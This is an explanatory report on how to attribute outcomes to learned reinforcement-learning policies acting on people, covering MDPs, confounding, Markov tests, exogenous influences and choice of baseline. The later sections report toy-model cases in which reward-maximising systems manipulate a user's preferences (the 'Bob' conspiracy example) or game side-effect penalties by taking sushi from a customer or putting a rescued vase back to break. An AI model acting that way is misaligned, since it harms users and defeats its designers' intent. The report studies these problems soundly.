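# Attributing outcomes to learned policies when the environment contains people and other influences

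## Background: learned policies, decision processes and causal effects

In the theory of sequential decisions, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A learned policy is one that a machine has acquired from data instead of one that a programmer wrote by hand. The policy behind a social media feed takes in a user's past clicks and viewing times and selects the next posts. A chatbot's policy takes in the conversation so far and selects the words of a reply. A health app's policy might take in the time of day, a step count and a stress rating, and choose whether to send a notification. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, review many systems that act on people in this way. They include tutoring programs that adjust the difficulty of questions to what a student seems to know, and HeartSteps, a phone-based program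 that suggests walks and that its researchers have revised between deployments.

The following example recurs throughout the rest of this report. Each evening an app decides whether to send a supportive message to a person who has signed up for help with low mood. It can use information such as the mood rating the person entered that day and whether they opened the last message. Work, friends and other apps also affect the person's week, but the app has no data on most of these influences. If the person's mood improves by Sunday, the messages may have helped, but so may a good dinner on Thursday or the passing of a deadline on Tuesday.

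Attributing outcomes to a learned policy draws on reinforcement learning and causal inference. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, provides the standard model of a policy and its environment. Causal inference, which developed mainly in statistics, epidemiology and economics, defines what an effect is. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) says the two fields developed with almost no contact, even though both deal with what would happen under different actions.

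### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. In the example, the agent is the part of the app that decides whether to send. The person is in the environment, along with their friends, their employer and every other app on the phone.

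Time is divided into steps, which here are evenings. At step t the environment is in state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and receives a numerical reward Rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁. For the app, the state might be today's mood and the number of messages sent this week, the action is to send a message or stay silent, and the reward might be tomorrow's mood rating. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' when the current state is s and the action is a. If the state were only mood, and mood were either low or fair, there would be four state-action pairs, and for each pair the probabilities of the two possible next moods would add up to one.

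A decision process is "Markov" if the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, so that earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Sutton and Barto call this a restriction on the state rather than on the process, meaning that the state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a bad Tuesday still affects a person on Friday, Friday's state must include some information about Tuesday. Gazi and colleagues point out that defining the state as the entire history to date always meets this requirement, though such a state is usually too large to learn from. Most treatments also assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. These assumptions are harder to meet when the environment includes people, for several reasons that the next section discusses.

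A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An app that sends a message whenever mood is low, and never otherwise, follows a policy in which these probabilities are all zero or one. The value of a policy is the total reward that one can expect while it runs:

V^π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | S₁ = s, actions follow π]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. γ can be read as the probability that the process continues for another step. With γ at 0.9, the process lasts ten steps on average, so the value in effect covers about ten evenings. Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted total when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. The sum over time matters because a message that cheers the person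 up tonight may also lead them to mute the app next week.

V^π(s) adds up all the reward received while the policy runs, whatever caused it, so a high value does not show that the policy had an effect. An app that stayed silent every evening would still have a high value if its user had kind friends and an easy month.

The model also implies a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to what it affects. An arrow runs from the state Sₜ to the action Aₜ, because the action depends on the state under the policy. Arrows run from Sₜ and Aₜ to the next state Sₜ₊₁, and from all three to the reward Rₜ. The pattern repeats the following evening. The assumptions lie in the missing arrows, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. No arrow runs directly from Monday's state to Wednesday's, and in the simplest version no hidden variable affects both an action and what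 comes after it. Friends and work are not separate variables in the diagram. What they do enters the model through the state if someone recorded it there, and otherwise as part of the randomness in P(s'|s,a).

### Contextual bandits and hidden states

Removing the arrow from the action to the next state gives a simpler model, the contextual bandit. The agent still sees a state, called the context in this literature, and still earns a reward that depends on the context and the action. But the action does not affect the next context, so the agent only needs to seek the best immediate reward. The model suits a clinical trial in which each decision concerns a new patient, because treating one patient does not change who arrives next. Gazi and colleagues consider it unlikely to fit a program that makes a long series of decisions about one individual. For the model to fit the evening app, tonight's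 message would have to have no effect on the user's mood tomorrow or their willingness to read another message.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent never sees the true state. The agent receives only an observation Oₜ, which carries partial or noisy information about that state. A mood rating is such an observation, since the person may have tapped "6" out of habit on the day of an argument with a friend. Because no single observation is enough, a good policy has to use the whole history of observations and actions. A process with a hidden state can look as if it has a long memory, even when the state itself satisfies the Markov property.

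### Potential outcomes

None of these models defines the effect of an action. The usual definition comes from Jerzy Neyman (1923) and Donald Rubin (1974), and its best-known exposition is Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). For one person on one evening, let Y(1) be the mood the person would have tomorrow if the app sent a message tonight, and Y(0) the mood they would have if it did not. Both are potential outcomes, and both are attributes of the person before the app acts. The effect of the message is the difference Y(1) − Y(0).

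An effect is therefore always relative to some alternative. A message may help someone compared with silence but harm them compared with a phone call from a friend, so a causal question has to specify its baseline. A later section covers that choice. The notation also requires that one person's outcome does not depend on what the app sends to other people.

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program, so nobody can see how the same child would have scored after the same year on the old one. Flicking a light switch on and off shows its effect on a lamp only if we assume that the lamp would have stayed dark if left alone and that earlier flicks have no lasting effect. Comparing the person's mood after a Monday with a message and a Tuesday without one requires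 the same two assumptions, which are much harder to believe about a human being in a changing week.

The statistical solution to this problem is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. Over a population of people or evenings, the average causal effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Some members of the population provide information about the first term and others about the second, so no member has to be in both conditions at once. However, the average may not describe any individual member. If messages cheer up half the users and irritate the other half to the same degree, the average effect is zero. As Holland warns, that figure may be irrelevant to any one user, however carefully one estimates it.

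### Observing an action and setting it

It is tempting to estimate the average effect by comparing recorded evenings with a message to recorded evenings without one. What this comparison gives, if the message has the same effect on everybody, is

average effect + {E[Y(0) | message] − E[Y(0) | no message]}

The term in braces is the gap in mood that would have existed between the two sets of evenings if the app had never sent a message. If the app sends messages on bad evenings, this gap is negative, so the messages could help and still be associated with worse moods the next day.

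An invented clinic described by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how far such a comparison can mislead. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a range, and only younger patients recover. Physicians give the better of two drugs to the oldest fifth and the worse drug to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, the better drug would cure 40 of 100 patients if all of them took it, and the worse drug would cure 30. In the clinic's records, however, none of the 20 patients on the better drug recovers, while 30 of the 80 on the worse drug do (37.5 percent). An analyst relying on these records would pick the wrong drug, and more records of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in that choice.

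The field uses different notation for the two quantities. P(y|a) is the probability of outcome y among observed cases in which the action was a. P(y|do(a)) is the probability of y if an intervention sets the action to a, replacing the mechanism that chose it before and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Similarly, do(π) replaces that mechanism with the policy π.

The distinction also applies within an MDP, because P(s'|s,a) can stand for either quantity. To plan well, an agent needs the probabilities that hold when it sets the action, but records of someone else's decisions may contain only the probabilities that hold when the action is observed. Bareinboim and colleagues give an artificial example of a warehouse where hidden operating errors affect both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. After a day with empty shelves and no order, the chance of full shelves the next day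 is 0.1 in the manager's records, but 0.82 when an outside system imposes the decision not to order. Both sets of probabilities satisfy the Markov property, so checking for it would not show which set one has.

They also prove that when a hidden variable may influence both actions and what follows them, any environment of the MDP form has a counterpart that produces the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards but responds differently when an agent sets the actions. Distinguishing the two environments requires knowledge about how the actions came about, or an experiment; more data of the same kind is not enough.

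### Confounders and randomisation

A variable that affects both which action was taken and the outcome, and so distorts the association between them, is a confounder. Age is one in the clinic. In the running example a heavy week at work would be one, if it lowers the person's mood and also makes the app more likely to write. When the records contain the confounders, an analyst can adjust for them. The method is to compare evenings with and without a message inside each group of evenings that are alike on the recorded variables x, and then to average over the groups according to how common they are:

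E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = Σₓ {E[Y | A=1, x] − E[Y | A=0, x]} P(x)

This is correct when the action is independent of the potential outcomes within each group. Statisticians call this condition no confounding given x.

Textbooks long defined a confounder more loosely, as any earlier variable associated with both the action and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that adjusting for some such variables creates bias. Suppose that the app sends messages only on days when the phone is online, that being online is unrelated to mood, and that moods are worse on busy days. The person fills in an afternoon questionnaire only if the phone is online and the day is not busy. Completed questionnaires are then associated with both messages and better moods, but a plain comparison of evenings with and without messages is already fair. Adjusting for the questionnaire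 introduces bias. When the questionnaire is missing, a message means the phone was online, so the person must have been busy. In that group, moods are therefore worse on average on evenings with a message.

VanderWeele and Shpitser tested six candidate definitions of a confounder against two requirements. Adjusting for all confounders should remove confounding, and each confounder should help to reduce or remove it in some context. Only one definition met both. It defines a confounder as a member of some set of earlier variables that is sufficient to remove confounding but would not be if any variable were dropped. Analysts therefore have to reason about sets of variables and about what causes what, rather than adjust for every recorded variable. The data alone cannot show whether a set is sufficient, so establishing this usually takes an experiment or strong assumptions.

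Randomisation removes the need for such a list. If a coin flip decides each evening whether the message goes out, work and friends still affect the person's mood, but they don't affect the coin. In the causal diagram, every arrow into the action disappears except the one from the coin. The potential outcomes are then independent of the action, so the term in braces above has an expected value of zero, and the plain difference in average mood estimates the average causal effect. This holds even for confounders that nobody has measured or thought of. Chance can still leave the two sets of evenings unequal in a small trial, but the imbalance tends to shrink as the number of evenings grows. Outside influences still make the estimate noisier, but they no longer bias it.

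### The question

The running example closely resembles StayWell at Home, a text-messaging program that researchers in California ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its protocol, *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19*, describes a plan to compare messages sent on a random schedule with messages chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers expected symptoms of depression and anxiety to fall further in the group with the algorithm. Participants received two texts a day for 60 days, one with advice on coping and one asking about their mood. *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* reports that a coding error caused everyone to receive random messages, so the researchers instead compared symptoms before and after the program.

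Symptoms fell, but the learned policy did not cause the improvement, since it never chose a message. It is hard to tell from a before-and-after comparison how much the random messages helped, because the pandemic was changing over the same weeks and people may sign up for such a program when they feel unusually bad, in which case many would have recovered anyway. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood*, a later analysis of two StayWell trials with 303 and 266 adults, found that mood ratings improved over the program but did not differ significantly by type of message. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a third phase that randomly assigned participants to messages chosen by the algorithm, random messages or no advice messages. This design can separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of the texts and of everything else in people's lives.

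Most learned policies run without such a comparison group. The app sends its messages over a week in which other things also happen to the person, and the person's mood rating is higher at the end than at the start. If the person feels better, how much of that is due to the app's policy?

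## What the Markov decision process leaves out about people

If the Markov decision process described people accurately, we could easily calculate how much the app's policy had helped. In the simplest version of the example, the person's mood each evening is either low or fair. Suppose that a fair mood has a 0.2 chance of turning low by the next evening. A low mood has a 0.3 chance of turning fair if the app stays silent and a 0.5 chance if it sends a message. If the app never sends a message, the person's mood will be fair on 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60 percent, of evenings in the long run. If the app sends one on every low evening, the share rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 percent. The policy's effect, compared with silence, is therefore about 11 percentage points.

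This calculation assumes that tonight's mood sums up everything relevant about the person's past, that the probabilities stay the same from month to month, and that a "fair" rating always means the same thing. It also treats friends, work and other apps as background chance. These assumptions can all fail when the environment is a person, and each failure has a different effect on the claim that the policy caused an improvement.

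### Information missing from the state

Two people may report a low mood on the same evening, one because they slept badly and the other because a parent is in hospital. The model gives them the same chance of feeling better the next day. It also treats someone who has read nine messages this week like someone who has read none. If unrecorded moods, memories and life events carry over from one evening to the next, the recorded state is not Markov.

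An effect estimated under one pattern of messages may therefore not hold under another. Suppose the 0.5 above came from a period when the app sent messages only occasionally. If messages become less effective when they arrive on every low evening, the chance of recovery might fall to 0.4. The share of fair evenings would then be 67 percent instead of 71, and the policy's effect about 7 points instead of 11. The original probabilities were correct for the period they came from, but the state should have included the number of recent messages.

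There is some evidence that human behaviour fits the Markov assumption less well than machine behaviour does. In *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on two public datasets of vehicles following other vehicles, defining the state as the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. Automated vehicles satisfied the assumption more often than human drivers, whose trajectories tended to depend on more of the past and varied more from one driver to the next. This result depends on the choice of state, and adding more variables, including what the driver could see further up the road, might narrow the difference.

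### Adding the past to the state

A common remedy is to add recent history to the state. In a k-th order MDP, the next observation and reward depend on the last k observations and actions, so a state that contains all of these is Markov again. Choosing k is difficult. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* that a state with too few past measurements is still incomplete, while one with too many leads to a very noisy policy. They developed a statistical test of the Markov assumption for sequential decisions, which an analyst can repeat for increasing k, starting at 1, until it no longer rejects the assumption.

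The test relies on the fact that in a Markov process the past and the future are independent given the present. It uses two statistical models. The forward model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the backward model reconstructs the previous observation and action from the current ones. If the current state contains everything relevant, the two models' errors are uncorrelated. The test multiplies the two errors, averages the products over the data, and rejects the Markov assumption if the average is too far from zero. It repeats this for many transformations of the variables to catch dependence that a simple correlation would miss. When the assumption is true, the expected average is zero as long as either model is correct, so the test is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

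*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) applied this test and a newer one, from *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023), to eight weeks of hourly data on six people with type 1 diabetes. The observations were blood glucose, food intake and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. At the 5 percent level, both tests rejected first-, second- and third-order processes, and neither rejected a fourth-order one. The past hour alone was therefore not enough to define the state, but there was no evidence that anything older than four hours mattered once the state included the last four.

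The same data also show that an incomplete state can lead to worse policies. Shi learned dosing policies from three patients at a time and used the other three patients' records to estimate how well the policies would control glucose, on a scale where zero means that glucose always stays in the normal range. Policies based on one hour of data scored −90.8, those based on four hours −52.6, and those based on ten hours −59.6. Looking back further than one hour helps a lot, but the case for exactly four hours is weaker, because the scores for higher orders rise and fall without a clear pattern (eight hours gives −54.9) and there were only six patients. Choosing the order by testing one value of k after another also has a general problem. According to *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024), the chosen order does not converge to the true one. One reason is that a test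 at the 5 percent level rejects true hypotheses about 5 percent of the time, however much data there is.

When part of the state is hidden, no fixed amount of recorded history may be enough. Shi illustrates this with a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can only listen for it, with a 15 percent chance of mishearing. In simulations with at least 100 recorded runs, the test almost always rejected every order up to seven. When the observations included the tiger's true location, the rejection rate fell to roughly what chance would produce. A person's grief, or a private plan to leave a job, may resemble the tiger's location, because each mood rating hints at it but collecting more ratings does not replace knowing it.

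Neither result of the test settles a causal question. A process can pass even if unrecorded events determine most of what happens. For example, if something new affects the person each day and has no effect the day after, the recorded moods are still Markov. As the warehouse example showed, passing also does not establish that the recorded probabilities hold when an agent sets the action. The test also assumes constant transition probabilities, so a failure may be due to a changing environment instead of a dependence on the past.

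### The whole history as the state

A defender of the MDP can reply that a state containing the entire history is always Markov. This is true even when the probabilities change over time, since a complete history also shows how much time has passed.

However, a complete history never repeats. In the two-mood example, a record of 30 evenings, each with a mood and a decision, can take 4³⁰ forms, which is more than a billion billion. To estimate the effect of a message after one particular history, an analyst would need some people with that history who then received a message and others who did not. The analyst would be lucky to find even one such person, and that person could not provide a second case, because their history would be longer by the next evening. The analyst therefore has to treat some different histories as equivalent, such as all those with the same last seven days. But this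 is another assumption about which parts of the past matter, which the whole-history state was supposed to avoid.

Gazi and colleagues describe two ways to make the problem smaller. One is to pool data from many users, which reduces noise but pulls the policy towards what suits the average user. The other is to draw a causal diagram and use it to find a smaller state that keeps the necessary information, though the state may omit some of that information if the diagram is wrong. An early diagram for the fifth deployment of HeartSteps included the walking suggestions, the user's engagement with the app, their daily commitment to being active, and context such as location.

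The reply's other weakness is that "history" can only mean recorded history. If the person argued with a friend on Tuesday and the app has no data on the argument, a longer record of mood ratings will not supply that data. If whoever chose the recorded actions knew about the argument, the association between messages and mood remains confounded.

### Probabilities that change over time

Stationarity, the assumption that transition probabilities stay constant, is also doubtful for people. Gazi and colleagues point out that society and digital health technology can change within a few years, altering the relationships between actions, states and rewards and sometimes the variables themselves. Participants can also differ between deployments. The first deployment of HeartSteps was for sedentary adults in the US Midwest, the next two were for adults with hypertension in the Northwest, and the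 fourth was for adults with obesity in the Southwest. If one deployment had better results than another, the reason could be the algorithm, the participants or changes in the intervening years.

The same problem arises with the evening app on a shorter timescale. Suppose that in winter a low mood has a 0.3 chance of turning fair without a message, and that longer days alone raise this to 0.5 in spring. The app starts sending messages in March, and they have no effect. The share of fair evenings still rises from 60 to 71 percent, the same improvement that the opening calculation attributed to the policy. Comparing users with similar people who did not have the app over the same months, instead of comparing April with January, would reveal the mistake.

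Drift also limits how long a correct claim stays true. An effect that the app had in winter may disappear in summer, when fewer people need cheering up, or after a phone software update hides notifications. Adding the season or the software version to the state may make the probabilities constant again, because an unrecorded variable can make a stable process look unstable. This works only for conditions that recur or that differ between people. If a pandemic affects everyone during the whole deployment, the analyst has no evenings without it for comparison.

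### Influences outside the agent's control

Engineers have studied systems in which the agent controls only part of the outcome, as in a person's life. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a cellular network. Whatever the controller does, news, special events and traffic accidents affect demand, which changes how many customers have slow connections. In another example, a car learns the fastest way to the office, but other drivers determine most of the travel time. The learner has to try each action many times to average out the outside variation.

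Their solution is to split the state into an exogenous part x, which the agent cannot affect, and an endogenous part e, which it may affect:

P(e', x' | e, x, a) = P(x' | x) · P(e' | e, x, a)

For the app, x might be the weather and the person's workload, and e might be their mood. Workload can affect mood, but neither mood nor messages can affect workload. Dietterich and colleagues also write the reward as a sum of two terms, one that depends only on x and one that may depend on everything. The value of a policy then splits in the same way:

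V^π(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V^π_end(e, x)

The first term is the same for every policy, so any difference in value between two policies comes entirely from the second. If the split is correct, the first term is a part of the outcome that the policy cannot have caused.

Removing the exogenous part of the reward can also save a lot of data. Under the bound that Dietterich and colleagues use, the number of trial runs that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If the exogenous part has a variance of 9 and the endogenous part 1, and the two are uncorrelated, removing the exogenous part cuts the variance from 10 to 1 and the number of runs tenfold. The saving disappears if the two parts tend to offset each other strongly enough.

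Later versions of the model make other assumptions that are hard to apply to people. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) assumes that exogenous factors do not affect the reward, so the weather could not affect the person's mood rating. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that these factors are drawn independently at each step, so a busy Monday would not make a busy Tuesday more likely.

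*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) assumes instead that the agent already knows how its actions affect the controllable part and has to learn only the outside process. This makes learning much easier, because the outside process unfolds in the same way whatever the agent does, so the agent does not need to experiment. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the reward it loses while learning no longer grows with the number of actions or controllable states. The assumption is reasonable in the paper's examples. A small trader knows how buying shares changes their cash and holdings, and a dam operator knows that tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release. There is no such formula for a person's mood after a message. An analyst who knew P(e' | e, x, a) for a person would already know the effect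 of the message, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

Deciding what belongs in x is also hard when the environment is social. Even for the reservoir, Maran and colleagues have to assume nearly vertical walls and little evaporation, since otherwise the water level would affect the net inflow. Friends respond to a person far more than rain responds to a reservoir. If a message prompts someone to call a friend, and the friend cheers them up, the friend's support is part of the message's effect. An analyst who has put friends in x will remove that support from the estimate and understate what the policy did. The opposite mistake, treating the weather as something the app might affect, makes the estimate less precise but does not bias the comparison.

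Dietterich and colleagues offer algorithms that search the data for exogenous components, whose next value, given their current value, does not depend on the action or the endogenous state. The search can detect only dependence that appears in the data. If the app had sent a message every evening, the action would never vary, and the search could not detect any effect of messages on mood. Even a correct split between exogenous and endogenous components does not settle every question of credit. If a message helps only after a good night's sleep, the benefit is assigned to the endogenous term, although the sleep was as necessary as the message.

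### Preferences that the policy can change

An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function, so an MDP of the app assumes that the person judges their evenings by the same standard throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. Its dynamic reward MDP adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate what happens. The transition function becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), and each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can therefore change both the person's situation and the standard by which they judge it.

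In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob hates the first exposure and gives it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each further exposure +100. If each reward is counted as he gives it at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. When the planning horizon is longer than two steps, the policy that maximises this total always shows Bob conspiracy theories, even though his original self would have wanted it never to do so.

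Adding θ to the state may well make it Markov, but somebody still has to decide which version of Bob should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the person's evaluations at each moment, their final evaluations, their initial ones, and those they would have had without the system. They find that each objective either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Even initial preferences can be a poor guide. In another example, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward by his initial standard would encourage him to become a poet and keep him miserable.

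These are toy models with chosen numbers, and the problem arises only when the reward functions disagree about which policy is best. Influence on preferences is also not always harmful. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can describe a different situation in which the influence looks desirable, and that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a therapy chatbot.

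The evening app's messages could raise mood ratings by changing how the person uses the scale. After a month of advice to be less self-critical, someone may enter "fair" for an evening they would once have called low. A randomised comparison could show that the policy raised the ratings. Claiming that it made the person better off also requires choosing between the earlier standard and the later one, and claiming that it changed the standard requires a baseline for how the standard would have developed without the policy.

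### Other decision makers

Doctors, employers, partners and other apps also make decisions that affect the person, often in response to the same mood. In a single-agent MDP, the transition probabilities average over what these others usually do. If they change their behaviour, the probabilities change, even if the person and the policy stay the same. A partner who sees that the app is sending encouragement may offer less of it. A rival app that is also learning may send more notifications because the first app has begun to hold the person's attention.

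Decision makers can also substitute for each other. Suppose a second app sends a message on every low evening when the first has not, and its messages work equally well. The person's mood is then fair on 71 percent of evenings whether or not the first app is running, because the second sends messages in its place. The share falls to 60 percent only if neither app runs. The first app's messages are the ones the person reads and responds to, but whether its policy made a difference depends on whether the comparison leaves the second app running.

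*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) mentions a model with several agents, the decentralised MDP, in which separate agents must coordinate. The apps on a person's phone usually have no shared goal and no access to each other's data, so an analyst studying one of them would seldom have the information to specify such a model. An app's users can also affect one another, so the policy may affect even someone who receives no messages.

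The company that runs the app also makes decisions. In the policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) describe companies' strategic use of machine learning as "human-driven RL", in which engineers do some of the exploring and adjusting. If the engineers rewrite the messages the same week the algorithm updates its policy, a rise in mood may be due to the new wording.

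### Choosing and documenting the model

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, and that evaluating a system's behaviour afterwards is therefore not enough. Designers decide whether people are part of the state, which of their behaviours count as observations, what the reward measures and how far ahead the system plans. In a social setting, these seemingly technical choices can amount to public policy decisions. Gilbert and colleagues list memorylessness as one of the simplifying assumptions that can contribute to unintended risks.

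The specification of an MDP can cause harm that has little to do with learning. In an example from Nashed and colleagues, a power company uses an MDP to set electricity prices. If the designers allow only a high price and a low one, the best available action will sometimes be to charge the high price when a normal price would have been enough. Comparing a learned policy with an older policy that used the same two prices would not reveal this harm, because customers overpay under both.

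The choice of horizon has similar consequences. In a model of clickbait from Carroll and colleagues, a system that considers only the next reward always recommends clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust. A longer horizon corrects this, but it also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile, as in Bob's case. On the choice of reward, Gilbert and colleagues ask whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos on a platform or from the company's decision to optimise a socially undesirable metric. Accepting the second explanation means attributing the outcome to the people who chose the reward, even if the learned policy selected every video.

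They propose that developers write a Reward Report for each system, stating which kinds of feedback the designers brought into scope, which performance metrics they considered, and why they thought the states, actions and rewards were appropriate. Developers would also specify when the report should be revised as evidence about the system and its surroundings comes in. The intended readers include trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations, and the aim is to let outsiders audit the designers' choices and contest them in court.

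The proposal is an argument about governance rather than a tested method, and an assumption can be wrong even when it is written down. Still, a Reward Report for the evening app would give an analyst facts that the mood ratings don't contain. It could record that the policy had access to mood ratings and app openings but not to sleep data, that the reward was the next day's rating, and that the engineers changed this reward on a particular date. The analyst would then know which variables could have influenced the choice of messages, and could avoid treating the weeks before and after the change as if a single policy had been running throughout.

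## Theory: what counts as the effect of a policy

The 11-point effect in the two-mood example was relative to silence. Other baselines give different figures for the same policy and person.

### Four baselines

The table below uses the same probabilities as before and assumes that a message on a fair evening has no effect. The learned policy sends a message on every low evening, and in the long run the person's mood is fair on 71 percent of evenings.

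| Baseline | What happens instead | Fair evenings | Effect of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | No messages | 60% | 11 points |
| Previous policy | A message on a random quarter of low evenings | 64% | 8 points |
| Simple rule | A message every evening | 71% | None |
| Random action | A coin flip every evening | 67% | 5 points |

All four effects are correct, but they matter to different people. Someone deciding whether to install the app needs the comparison with no system, while a company deciding whether to release an update needs the comparison with the previous policy. The other two baselines show whether it was worth learning when to send messages. In this example, a rule that needs no data does just as well as the learned policy for the person's mood, although it sends more than three times as many messages.

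"No system" can mean at least two things. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a system nobody deployed differs from one that is present but inactive, because an inactive system can still affect its surroundings. An installed app that never sends a message may still prompt users for a mood rating every evening, and some may feel worse for having to think about their mood.

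A social media feed has to show posts in some order, so doing nothing is not an option. Chronological order is a common substitute, but it has its own effects, such as giving more space to accounts that post often. The effect of a random feed depends on what people have posted.

The previous policy is usually the easiest baseline to run, because the company already has it. However, comparing each update only with the one before it can hide a trend. If each of 20 updates lowers the share of fair evenings by half a percentage point, no single comparison will look alarming, but the share will end up ten points lower than it was under the original policy.

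### Side effects and the starting state

Researchers in AI safety met the same problem when they tried to stop agents from causing needless damage. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room is unlikely to think of a separate penalty for everything it might break on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a general penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

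r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s'ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s' is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty should cover only the changes that the agent causes, so choosing s' means deciding what would have happened without the agent.

The simplest baseline for measuring a policy's effect is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. When the customer eats the sushi, the world no longer matches its starting state, so the agent is penalised for a change the customer made. With two of the three distance measures, the agent learned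 to take the dish off the belt. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The third measure didn't produce this result, but only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.

A before-and-after comparison of someone's mood has the same flaw, because it also uses the starting state as its baseline. If designers penalised the app for every departure from a user's original habits, they would give it an incentive to discourage a new job or a new relationship, even if the app had nothing to do with either.

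### The inaction baseline

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. With this baseline, all the penalties led to nearly ideal behaviour in the restaurant.

The inaction baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. In another simulation, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

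The inaction baseline correctly attributes the saved vase to the agent. The problem comes from the penalty, which applies to every effect, including the one the designer wanted. An analyst who only wants to measure a policy's effect, not penalise it, can use this baseline and avoid the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether the baseline should be a good way to behave. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, intend it to represent what happens by default. The default may be bad, but the agent did not cause it. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy, and inaction is often unsafe. If an agent is driving on a motorway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash, so almost any driving looks good in comparison.

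Using inaction as the default helps with attribution because it separates what the policy changed from what would have happened anyway. But by this standard, doing nothing never has an effect. If a user tells the app that they are in danger and it does not respond, its silence counts as having no effect, though it may have a large effect compared with a policy of giving the user a crisis line's number.

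### Doing nothing at each step

To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had behaved as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. The agent receives a penalty for taking the vase off the belt only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty with this baseline performed well in the vase simulation.

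Its main weakness is that it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. The remedy in the 2018 paper is to simulate doing nothing for many more steps from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compare the two futures.

The 2020 paper gives an example in which this remedy fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulated futures lead to a penalty for the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task.

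Stepwise inaction also works badly when inaction is dangerous. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent drives a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Starting the baseline earlier does not always help, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, as Lindner and colleagues note.

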